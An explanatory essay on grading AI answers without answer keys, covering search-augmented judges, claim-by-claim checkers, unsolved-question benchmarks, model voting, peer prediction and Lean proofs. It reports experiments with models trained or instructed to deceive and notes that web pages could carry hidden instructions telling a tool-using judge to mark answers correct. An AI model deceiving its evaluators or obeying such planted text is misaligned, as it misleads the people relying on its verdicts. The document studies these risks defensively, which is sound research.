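An unaided judge does worst on questions it can't answer itself, so one remedy is to let it look up facts while it grades, as Badshah and colleagues do with SAGE. SAGE needs no reference answer, and its evidence is as recent as the web pages it finds. For short questions about public facts, this approach can replace the reference in many cases. Long reports are harder, because a checker may have to verify hundreds of claims, and even experts often misjudge them.

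### How does SAGE check an answer?

SAGE uses a single LLM for everything except the search itself. It works in rounds of four steps:

1. The model writes a search query. At first it sees only the question, so a wrong answer can't steer the search.
2. A search engine returns up to three results, each with a title, a web address and a short extract. SAGE doesn't open the pages.
3. The model summarizes the results.
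4. The model compares the summary with the answer and notes what is still missing or unclear.

Each new query builds on the evidence and notes so far. After three rounds, the model reads the whole record, judges the answer true or false, and briefly explains why. Checking one answer takes three searches and ten calls to the model.

One question was which of two tennis players, Javier Frana or Sherwood Stewart, was born first. A model answered Stewart, giving his birth year as 1957 and Frana's as 1966. SAGE's first query, "Javier Frana birthday", confirmed 1966 but found nothing about Stewart, so SAGE searched for "Sherwood Stewart tennis birthdate" and found June 6, 1946. The model's birth year for Stewart was off by 11 years, but SAGE accepted the answer because Stewart was still born first. Grading against a key containing only Stewart's name would have led to the same verdict without revealing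 the mistake.

SAGE can also catch outdated answers without anyone updating an answer key. When a model was asked about the last perfect game in baseball, it answered with Félix Hernández's from August 2012. SAGE found a later one, thrown by Domingo Germán in June 2023, and rejected the answer.

The final prompt lets the judge use its own knowledge when the evidence is inconclusive, so some verdicts may still rely on the memory that the search was supposed to replace.

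### How well does SAGE agree with people?

The test used 300 questions from each of five datasets: AmbigQA, HotpotQA, NQ-Open, TriviaQA and FreshQA. HotpotQA's questions require combining facts from several sources. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered the questions and served as judges. Three graduate researchers marked the answers to AmbigQA and HotpotQA, 1,800 in total. The table shows agreement with their majority verdict, measured by Cohen's kappa. GPT-4o-mini is the judge in the last two columns.

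| Answers from | Dataset | EM | F1 | GPT-4 with the reference | Judge from memory | Judge with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | AmbigQA | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | AmbigQA | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini | AmbigQA | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
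| Gemini | HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.69 |

SAGE did much better in every row than the same judge working from memory. It did better than GPT-4 with the reference on AmbigQA but worse on HotpotQA. On GPT-3.5's HotpotQA answers, even exact match agreed with people more often than SAGE did. The models had to finish with "So the answer is:", which makes string matching easier than on ordinary chat replies.

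A kappa of 0.70 still leaves many errors. Because about half of the HotpotQA answers were right, this kappa means that SAGE and the human graders disagreed on roughly 15% of the answers.

The reference-guided judge in this comparison was also rather weak. In Badshah and Sajjad's earlier study, even Mistral 7B reached a kappa above 0.8 on both datasets. The answers came from partly different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that a good reference-guided judge would match or beat SAGE there, and that a sound reference is still worth using where one exists.

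On the three datasets without human labels, the researchers compared SAGE with the reference-guided GPT-4. Search helped little on TriviaQA, where the judges already agreed with GPT-4 on about 80% to 85% of answers when judging from memory. On NQ-Open, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87% of its own answers when judging from memory and 67% with SAGE, while GPT-4 accepted only 54% using the references. SAGE may have been too lenient, but Kamalloo and colleagues had already shown that the NQ-Open key rejects many right answers. Measuring how much each explanation contributes would require people to check the disputed answers.

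### Does the gain come from searching or from repeating the search?

SAGE makes ten model calls where an ordinary judge makes one, so part of its advantage could come from the extra computation. Badshah and colleagues tested several simpler methods on GPT-4o-mini's answers. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in all of them, and one method, a three-model vote, added two other models as judges.

| Method | Kappa, AmbigQA | Kappa, HotpotQA |
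|---|---|---|
| One verdict from memory | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Majority of ten verdicts from memory | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Majority of three models, from memory | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One search, then a verdict | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| One SAGE round | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three SAGE rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

The ten verdicts from memory use as many model calls as SAGE but gain far less, so the evidence clearly matters. One search provides about half of SAGE's total gain on AmbigQA and more than 60% on HotpotQA. Summarizing the results and checking for gaps adds a little, and the two extra rounds raise kappa by another 0.17 on AmbigQA but only 0.06 on HotpotQA. With 300 answers per dataset, each kappa has a margin of error of very roughly 0.05 to 0.1, so the 0.06 gain could be noise. A fourth round made the results worse because redundant and irrelevant evidence piled up.

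The choice of search engine matters too. The main experiments used Google results through Serper. Switching to Tavily, another search service, lowered kappa from 0.91 to 0.70 on AmbigQA, but only from 0.70 to 0.67 on HotpotQA. With a single Tavily search, kappa on HotpotQA was 0.36, no better than when the judge relied on memory. A benchmark that uses such a judge should therefore report its search engine as well as its model.

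SAGE costs about $0.0043 per answer at April 2026 prices, including $0.003 for three searches at $1 per thousand. Each answer takes roughly 26 seconds to grade, 23 of which are spent running SAGE's model. Grading 50 models on 300 questions would cost about $65. The hypothetical budget for an answer key to 200 expert questions was $92,000, though those questions would be much harder to check.

### What does the agreement with people prove?

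As in Badshah and Sajjad's study, the graders saw the reference answers and used them as their main standard, although they could look things up when unsure. Their agreement with SAGE therefore partly reflects how well the web matches the key. If SAGE finds a correct answer that the key lacks, the graders may count its verdict as an error.

In two cases from the published error analysis, the human verdicts may be wrong. In the first, a model answered that Guglielmo Marconi was the first to communicate by wireless telegraphy. SAGE rejected the answer after finding an 1895 demonstration by Jagadish Chandra Bose. The researchers classed this rejection as a reasoning error, but a historian could defend it. In the second, a model wrote that Sarah Michelle Gellar was the *Roseanne* star in *Scream 2*. SAGE rejected the answer after finding that the star was Laurie Metcalf. The researchers classed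 this rejection as a false negative caused by hallucination, but the evidence printed with the case supports it.

The analysis covers 100 disagreements between SAGE and the human graders:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong reasoning from adequate evidence | 32% |
| Misunderstood question | 23% |
| Incomplete evidence | 15% |
| Hallucinated rationale when the evidence was unclear | 13% |
| Conflicting evidence | 7% |

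The shares add up to only 90%, but the largest group is cases where the search succeeded and the judge misused the results. Better retrieval can't fix these, but a better judge might. All three models in the test are weak by 2026 standards. A current model would probably reason better about the search results, but it would also know more of the answers from memory, so searching would help less.

To test SAGE independently of the key, people would have to research the answers themselves before seeing the references. This matters most for FreshQA, where the references dated from December 2024 and the experiments took place in 2025, so a judge's correct decision could be marked wrong if it relied on a newer fact.

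The questions are also old and widely published, so a judge's search may find a copy of the dataset that includes the reference answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this problem in agents that answer medical exam questions. The agent found a page with both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark, and for about 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA. The study didn't test judges, but a judge searching for the same kind of question could find the same pages. Badshah and colleagues don't report how many of SAGE's snippets came from copies of the datasets. Blocking known copies and testing on unpublished questions would show whether SAGE's agreement depends on those copies.

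### Can the judge trust what it finds?

SAGE looks for contradictions between sources but doesn't weigh their credibility, so it can't discount an outdated claim that several pages repeat. *Attacks by Content* notes that automated fact-checking has not traditionally included judging sources, so this limitation isn't unique to SAGE.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) shows why this is hard to fix with a prompt. The paper tested six models on a claim backed by impossible statistics. When the claim appeared alone and the prompt asked for a statistical review, all six models criticized it every time. When it was one of four sources, the impossible numbers increased the models' trust in it almost as much as valid ones did. Explicit instructions to verify the claims didn't solve the problem. A search-augmented judge also has to compare several sources, so it may miss errors that it would notice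 if it read one source alone.

The risk from wrong or planted information is probably smaller for everyday facts. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that assistants with web search mostly cited highly credible sources. The danger is greater for questions that few good pages cover, which are also the questions where a judge most needs outside evidence.

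### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A single true-or-false verdict makes little sense for a biography or a report, which may contain dozens of true claims and a few false ones. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each text into short statements of one fact each and checked every statement against Wikipedia:

FActScore = supported facts / all facts in the text

Suppose a model writes that Michael Jordan, a basketball player born in Brooklyn in 1963, returned to the NBA in 1996. The sentence contains four facts: his profession, his birthplace, his birth year and the year he returned. Only the last is wrong, so the score is 3/4. A model's overall score is the average over all the texts it writes, excluding requests it declines.

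The formula assumes that people can agree on whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. Even there, a true fact that is missing from Wikipedia counts as unsupported.

The score also ignores omissions. One biography of Mary I of England describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it. Every fact in it could be right, but the reader would still miss something essential. For the same reason, a model can raise its score by writing less, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting how many facts a model states and what share of requests it declines.

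Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and has a model check each fact. They report an error rate below 2%, but this is the difference between the average human and automatic scores, not the share of wrong verdicts. Errors in opposite directions cancel out. On InstructGPT's biographies, where people found 42.5% of the facts supported, a checker that tossed a coin would have an "error rate" of only 7.5%. The version that came within 2 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was 10 points off for Perplexity's search assistant, so the best checker depended on the model under test.

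SAFE, from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It splits a long answer into facts, sends search queries for each one and has an LLM decide whether the results support it. This extends the method to facts that Wikipedia lacks, but the LLM relies on whatever the search returns.

Developers now use this kind of check to measure how often their models make things up. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one in which the model o3 lists an answer's factual claims, then checks them on the web in batches of ten and marks each as true, false or unsure. OpenAI used a similar grader with web access on replies to real ChatGPT requests, and the grader's verdicts matched people's on 75% of claims. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

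In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the share of claims that grader marked wrong ranges from 4.5% for GPT-5's reasoning model to 12.9% for GPT-4o. The exact rates are uncertain because the grader and the human reviewers disagreed far more often than any of the models erred. The large gap between those two models is more convincing, if the grader makes similar mistakes on both. The 0.2-point gap between o3 and GPT-4o is too small to show which is more accurate.

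### What if the experts' labels are wrong?

Researchers need reliable human labels to test whether such checkers work. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable these labels are for reports by deep research agents. They recruited PhD-level specialists to propose research questions in their own fields and then check claims from the resulting reports. The researchers hid claims with known answers among these claims. Most were real sentences with an error added, such as a misattributed citation or an overstated finding.

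The experts judged only 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Of these claims, 120 contain a planted error, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. At most 23 of the experts' 56 wrong verdicts were on sound claims, so they missed at least 33 planted errors, more than a quarter of the total. This shows that a single expert's approval is weak evidence that a technical claim is correct. The 39% error rate can't be assumed to hold for expert labels on ordinary claims, though, because planted errors were much more common here than natural ones.

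Huang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the labels open to revision, in a process they call audit-then-score:

1. Experts label the claims and explain their reasons.
2. An AI agent checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it has to submit evidence.
3. An expert compares the two explanations and changes the label if the agent's case is stronger.
4. The researchers score the agent against the revised labels.

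Over three rounds of audits, with a better agent each time, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9%. They didn't simply defer to the agent, which in the first round was right on about 73% of the claims, less than the experts achieved after seeing its evidence. They corrected 32 of their own mistakes and rejected 19 wrong verdicts from the agent, but it misled them on 4 claims. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims again.

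On another 16 claims, the expert and the agent were both wrong, and the audit corrected none of them. The main weakness of using disagreement to find errors is that it misses mistakes both sides share. Huang and colleagues plan to let agents do most future audits, with experts checking the results periodically. Hidden claims with known answers will still be important then, since they can reveal mistakes that all the agents make.

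Finding evidence automatically improved the labels, but labeling still took a lot of expert time. The full benchmark has 944 claims and took over 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes per claim. Audits accounted for about a third of the experts' time on the test set.

### How well do claim checkers work on research reports?

The next table compares several checkers on the revised labels, with scores in percent. All rows except the last use GPT-4.1. Precision and recall refer to the supported claims.

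| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9 | 76.3 | 40.6 | Negligible |
| FIRE, which searches until it is confident | 58.5 | 69.2 | 58.3 | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1 | 66.7 | 98.9 | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3 | 76.4 | 89.0 | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4 | 85.7 | 88.2 | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2 | 87.9 | 91.9 | Not reported |

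About 59% of the test claims are supported, so accepting every claim would beat SAFE and match FIRE. SAFE rejects most of the supported claims because the evidence for a technical statement may be spread across a paper and rarely appears in search snippets. GPT-Researcher has the opposite problem and accepts nearly everything on a related topic.

DeepFact-Eval, the same researchers' checker, reads the whole report for context and then searches for relevant documents. It summarizes each document, generates specific follow-up questions about it, and searches again if the evidence is still insufficient. For a claim that a treatment works in adults, for example, it might generate a question about how old the patients in a cited trial were.

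DeepFact-Eval's lead is probably somewhat inflated. It was the challenger in two of the three audit rounds, so it could dispute any label it disagreed with, and the experts accepted some of its arguments. SAFE, FIRE and GPT-Researcher could not challenge labels. A fairer comparison would let every checker do so before any checker is scored. Still, the 27-point gap to SAFE is too large for this advantage alone to explain, given how few supported claims SAFE recognized.

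The price also limits how widely it can be used. Checking a report with 200 claims would cost $232 one claim at a time, or $42 in groups of ten. Checking only the most important claims would cost less, but someone has to choose them.

### Judges that can do more than search

Searching is one of several ways a judge can gather evidence. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that run code, inspect files, examine parts of an image or query a database. Its definition of agent-as-a-judge requires a judge to obtain evidence, verify something specific or reconsider a verdict in light of another check. Asking several models for an overall score and taking a vote doesn't qualify.

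They write the process as a loop. At step t, the judge has a record sₜ of the task and everything it has learned so far. It chooses a check aₜ and gets a result oₜ, and an update rule u adds these to the record:

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

After T checks, the judge gives its verdict based on the final record. In SAGE, each check is a web search and T is always 3. DeepFact-Eval can stop early if it has enough evidence, or continue until it reaches its budget.

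The same loop can help grade agents' work. If two agents both report that they cancelled a booking, a judge with access to the booking system can check which of them did. This avoids writing an expected answer for each case, though someone still has to give the judge access and tell it what counts as success.

Tools don't always make a judge better. You et al. compared judges on JudgeBench, where a judge picks the correct answer from a pair, so guessing would score about 50%. TIR-Judge, which can run code, scored 66.7%, while RM-R1, which only reasons, scored 67.7%. The other four agentic judges scored between 44.8% and 51.9%. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, TIR-Judge beat every judge without tools by about ten points. The judges use different underlying models, and both benchmarks supply fixed pairs of answers, so we can learn little from these results about how much a judge gains by finding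 missing evidence.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested tools by giving them to judges that compare two answers. The tools often improved the verdicts on long factual answers and especially on difficult programming tasks, but the results on advanced mathematics were mixed. So the tool has to suit the task. Running a program can show that it fails, whereas a web search may find only a discussion of a similar problem.

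Giving a judge access to tools also creates risks. A web page could contain hidden instructions to mark an answer correct, and a judge that can operate a booking system could change the record it was supposed to inspect. Read-only access would prevent the judge from changing records but would not protect it from hidden instructions.

### What can't search settle?

A judge can only find evidence that someone has recorded and made accessible. It can't look up a private conversation or next year's inflation rate. DeepFact-Eval can compare a scientific claim with published papers, but it can't run an experiment when the papers conflict or nobody has studied the question. Checking each claim in a plan also won't show whether the plan is wise or omits the most important risk, so judging that still requires a rubric or a human reader.

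Even for ordinary facts, failing to find evidence doesn't make a claim false. SAGE has only two possible verdicts, so it tends to reject what it can't confirm. In one case, it rejected an answer about the actor Donnie Yen's wushu tournament wins that human graders had accepted, because its searches found no record of the wins. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) instead has its judge mark claims as right, wrong or unknown, which keeps a failed search separate from a contradiction.

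The benchmark's designers then have to decide how to score claims that the judge marks as unknown. Suppose a report has 20 claims, of which the judge marks 14 right, 2 wrong and 4 unknown. The report scores 70% if unknown claims count as wrong and 87.5% if they are left out. Counting them as wrong penalizes true claims that are hard to find online, while leaving them out lets a model improve its score by replacing false claims with ones the judge can't check.

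## What can be scored when nobody knows the answer?

Some questions have no known answer, so a judge has no reference answer to compare a response with. One example, from a mathematics site, is the question of how large a polyhedron's volume can be if its edge lengths add up to 1. The hypothetical $92,000 budget for 200 exam questions could not buy a reference for this one, because no expert knows the answer.

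Unsolved questions make attractive tests because a right answer would be useful in itself and a model can't have memorized it. The problem of grading without a reliable answer key may also become more common, since fewer people will be able to write one as models overtake experts on more tasks.

### How UQ chose its questions

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, built a benchmark of 500 unsolved questions. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites on Stack Exchange, a network where volunteers answer other people's questions, and filtered them in three steps:

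1. Simple rules kept 33,916 questions that were at least two years old, had plenty of views and votes, and had no answers at all.
2. GPT-4o tried to answer each question. Another model, o4-mini, then judged whether the question was clear, objective and solvable in principle, and whether GPT-4o had probably failed. This left 7,685.
3. Human reviewers cut these to 500.

About four-fifths of the questions come from science sites, which include mathematics. Others are about old computers or history, or ask for the title of a science-fiction book given part of its plot.

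An unanswered question isn't always hard. The right person may never have seen it, or a solution may exist elsewhere. The vote and view requirements make this less likely but can't rule it out.

### How the validators work

Nie and colleagues use LLM judges to discard wrong answers and leave the rest to human experts. They call these judges validators, because passing one doesn't prove that an answer is right. The standard validator uses o3 and has three stages:

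1. The judge reads the answer, infers what question it was written for and compares that with the real question. An answer about the largest polyhedron with a given surface area would fail, because the question was about edges.
2. The judge looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. The judge decides whether the answer is correct and complete.

Each of the three stages produces three verdicts, and a single negative verdict eliminates the answer. If a wrong answer had a 70% chance of passing each of the nine verdicts independently, it would survive only 4% of the time. A right answer with a 95% chance each time would survive 63% of the time. But nine verdicts from one model are far from independent, and the real validator does much worse than this.

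### Is it easier to check an answer than to find one?

The method depends on answers being easier to check than to find, as they are for some problems. For example, finding two factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check 83 and 97 by multiplying them.

Nie and colleagues tested the idea on 500 hard questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, as a stand-in for unsolved questions, although the exam's answer key has many errors. The model o3 answered 20% of the 500 questions correctly. When it judged other models' answers without seeing the key, 65% of its verdicts were right. As models got stronger, they improved faster at checking answers than at producing them.

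These two percentages aren't comparable, though. Random guessing would get 50% of the verdicts right but almost none of the answers. In the main comparison of validators, only 65 of 500 answers were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right 87% of the time, more often than any of the validators.

It is more informative to ask how many of the accepted answers are right. The published percentages imply these counts:

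| Validator | Answers accepted | Correct ones among them | Precision | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: accept everything | 500 | 65 | 13% | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 445 | 59 | 13% | 6 |
| o3, simple prompt | 246 | 51 | 21% | 14 |
| o3, three stages | 71 | 22 | 31% | 42 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must accept | 40 | 16 | 40% | 49 |

(A few verdicts are missing for o3, so its three-stage row covers 496 answers.)

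The three-stage validator therefore provides some information. About one in three of the answers it accepts is correct, compared with one in eight among all answers. But it also rejects about two-thirds of the correct answers, which is a serious loss when correct answers are rare and valuable.

Weaker validators don't rank models reliably. Across six validators of different strength, each of four models came first at least once, and only the strongest validator reproduced the true order. Simple validators also overrated answers from their own model or related models, but the three-stage version removed most of this bias.

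We are assuming that any of this carries over to unsolved questions. Nie and colleagues tried the same validators on 30 Stack Exchange questions with known answers and saw a similar pattern. But the sample is small, and its questions had already been solved, which is the most important difference from the real ones.

Precision could also fall sharply on unsolved questions even if the validator's acceptance rates stayed the same. On the exam questions, the three-stage version accepted 34% of correct answers and 11% of wrong ones. If only 20 of 1,000 answers to unsolved questions were correct, it would accept about 7 correct answers and about 110 wrong ones, for a precision of 6%.

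### What did the experts find?

At release, o3-pro did best, with answers that passed the validator on 75 of the 500 questions (15%). At least one model's answer passed on 144 questions. By September 2025, experts or the original askers had checked answers to 91 of these questions and confirmed a correct answer to 10.

| Model | Answers that passed | Checked by people | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
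| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |

The true success rate may be somewhat higher than 10 in 91, because reviewers can often refute an answer more easily than they can confirm it. Many of the wrong answers cited publications that don't exist. The validator missed this because it had no web access, so a judge with web search might have done better.

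The table also gives a reason not to use validator passes as a score. The validator, which runs on o3, passed more answers from o3 than from Gemini, but people confirmed more of Gemini's. The counts are too small to establish that the validator favors o3's answers.

Human checking seems to have become the bottleneck. UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page lists nine models and the same total of 10 solved questions, and its only news item is from August 2025. GPT-5 had the most answers that passed the validator, 88, but none has been confirmed. The page doesn't say how many of them people have checked, so they may all be unchecked. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, includes among UQ's weaknesses its dependence on volunteers to check answers, ambiguous questions and unreliable validators.

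UQ thus avoids the cost of writing references but needs experts after the test. Readers can't learn much about current models from its leaderboard until someone pays for that work or volunteers to do it.

### Can models vote on the answer?

If experts are scarce, a cheaper method is to ask several models the same question and treat the most common answer as correct. This works well when the models' errors are independent. For example, if five such models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, at least three will be right on about 84 of them.

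Now suppose that all five models have learned the same 20 falsehoods, so they all give the same wrong answer to each of the 20 questions about them. Each model still scores 70 overall because it gets 87.5% of the other 80 questions right, and the models' errors on those 80 are independent.

| | All errors independent | 20 errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is correct | 84 | 79 |
| All five agree | 17 | 61 |
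| All five agree and are wrong | 0 | 20 |

Adding more models would push the first majority score toward 100, but the second could never exceed 80. Unanimous answers are almost always correct when errors are independent, but a third of them are wrong with the shared misconceptions.

Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random wrong choices would match 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Some of these errors may be right answers to questions with a wrong key. When the researchers used one model's answers as the key, scores were too high for weaker models that repeated its mistakes and too low for stronger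 models that avoided them.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models answered multiple-choice questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors were one reason, as models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also counted weak and strong models equally. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but this partly reflects lucky guesses, and without a key nobody knows which model to believe.

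Agreement between model families usually makes an answer more likely to be right, but it is much weaker evidence than the same agreement between independent sources. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) goes too far when it concludes from a small test that agreement between model families isn't evidence of correctness.

Giving better judges more weight helps with one of these problems. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimate each judge's reliability without human labels, from comparisons of pairs of texts. If texts i and j have qualities qᵢ and qⱼ, the model for judge k is

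P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(qᵢ − qⱼ)/σₖ))

The method estimates the qualities and every judge's σ together. A judge whose preferences are inconsistent, or don't fit the ranking that best explains the whole panel's preferences, gets a large σ and less influence. The method ranked texts better than a plain average of the judges. But if most of the panel prefers longer answers, the one judge that ignores length will look unreliable.

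### How does peer prediction work?

Peer prediction also compares models' answers, but it doesn't require them to match. It rewards an answer for how well it helps someone predict what others will say. Economists developed it to get honest reports from people when nobody could check the truth. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to LLMs.

Each round has a source, whose answer is being scored, a target, which is another model that answered the same question, and a predictor. The predictor can be a very small model. It calculates how probable the target's answer is before and after it reads the source's answer:

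score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The source's final score is the average over all targets and predictors. Suppose the predictor gives the target's answer a probability of 0.10 before it reads anything from the source:

| Source's answer | Probability afterward | Score (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.40 | log(0.40/0.10) = 1.39 |
| Vague | 0.10 | log(0.10/0.10) = 0 |
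| Misleading | 0.05 | log(0.05/0.10) = −0.69 |

Real answers run to hundreds of words, so their probabilities are minute, but only the ratio matters.

Unlike a vote, this rule can reward a source that disagrees with the target. In the question about Abigail's telephone lease, the right expense was $7,875 and the tempting wrong answer was $3,000, her first payment. A source that explains the lease correctly also mentions that payment, which might raise the predictor's probability of a target's "$3,000" from 0.05 to 0.15. The source would then score log 3, or 1.10, whereas a vote would count the two answers as disagreeing.

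But another source that also answered $3,000 might raise the probability to 0.60 and score 2.48. Peer prediction therefore reduces the damage from shared errors but doesn't eliminate it.

### When does it hold up against deception?

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models have the same beliefs about how likely different answers are and how those answers relate. No model can expect to raise its score by being the only one to lie, and no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score. A model is honest if it reports what it believes, even when that is a common misconception, so this doesn't guarantee correct answers. The theorem also assumes that models try to maximize the score, either because developers trained them on it or because they reason about it.

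Real models don't have identical beliefs. A second theorem allows them to differ, provided that all their beliefs come from the same distribution and the numbers of participants n and predictors m are both large enough:

n, m ≥ 16(I + L)/ε × log((I + L)/ε + K/δ)

In the formula, I limits how strongly one answer can affect the probability of another, and L limits how far two models' probabilities can differ. K is the number of possible answers, ε is the most a model could gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I = L = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many predictors. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each, even with I and L still at 1. Smaller groups may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The experiments used only a handful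 of models.

The experiments used 37,079 questions with known answers, but the scoring method did not use those answers. In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to deceive, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Training on an LLM judge's ratings instead worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

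In other tests, the participants were copies of one model, some instructed to deceive. LLM judges did worse than random guessing at identifying the honest copies when the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the predictor. Qiu and colleagues argue that a strong predictor can work out much of the answer alone, while a weak one depends on the source, so helpful and misleading sources get very different scores from it. However, small predictors did not always do better. In one table, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing, and the highest figure came from a predictor larger than the participants.

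The method can also fail when deception is common. With four participants and a predictor nearly as large, honest models scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller predictor, honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The theorems cover a model that deceives alone, not a group that colludes.

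Honesty is also easier to recognize than a right answer. The next table shows how the scores for single answers correlated with correctness. The participating models had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Size of predictor or judge | 135M | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| LLM judge | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but an ordinary judge still had the best result. When averaged over whole subjects, peer prediction scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02) and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). The method is most promising for technical questions, when the models being compared are much stronger than any trusted judge and most of them are honest. Every question in these tests had a known answer, so using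 the method on unsolved questions would rest on the same assumption as UQ's validators.

### Answers that carry their own proof

Some answers need neither a reference nor a vote because anyone can verify them mechanically. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof is code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. The check is just as strong when the proof comes from a model that often produces false or misleading answers.

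In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that encodes the prime numbers. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, he released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable paper. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, after establishing that the formal statement matches the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs. They could do this without understanding the argument, which may take mathematicians years. On the day of the release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by a different author that claimed to prove the same hypothesis in ordinary prose. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours, but no kernel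 can check a prose proof and settle whether it is correct.

Lean also makes it possible to build a benchmark from unsolved problems. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave models 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. A model succeeds if it proves or disproves the conjecture, so nobody has to know in advance whether it is true. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), at an average cost of about $10 per success. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention.

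The statement itself can still contain errors. If a conjecture about positive whole numbers accidentally includes 0, a model might disprove it with 0 and leave the intended conjecture unresolved. Adamczewski chose number sequences partly because their definitions are simple, but he still expects some of the statements to be wrong. The score also depends slightly on the checking software. A second checker rejected the solutions to five of the 147 conjectures and accepted solutions to two others that the main checker had missed, for a total of 144. A model that fails may also have found a sound argument but been unable to write it in Lean.

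Most free-form answers can't be proved this way because nobody can state the question in exact definitions. Lean can't express what makes advice sound or an explanation clear, and it has no access to the evidence that would settle a question about history. Even in theoretical science, some benchmarks rely on expert readers. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) has 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, and it favors those where a reader can examine a decisive step or repeat an important calculation. UQ's questions about half-remembered science-fiction stories have no such step, so someone has to find the story and the person who asked has to recognize it.

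## How many human labels are still needed?

People still have to read some free-form answers, but perhaps not all. A practical compromise is to have an LLM judge grade every output and people grade a small random sample, then use the sample to correct the judge. How much work this saves depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the human ones. For the newest models, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, and it usually saves less.

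### Correcting the judge with a sample

The standard method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and other statisticians published in *Science* in 2023:

estimate = judge's average on the pool + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose a model has answered 10,000 questions and people grade 300 of the answers, chosen at random:

| | Judge accepts | People accept |
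|---|---|---|
| 300 sampled answers | 240 (80%) | 216 (72%) |
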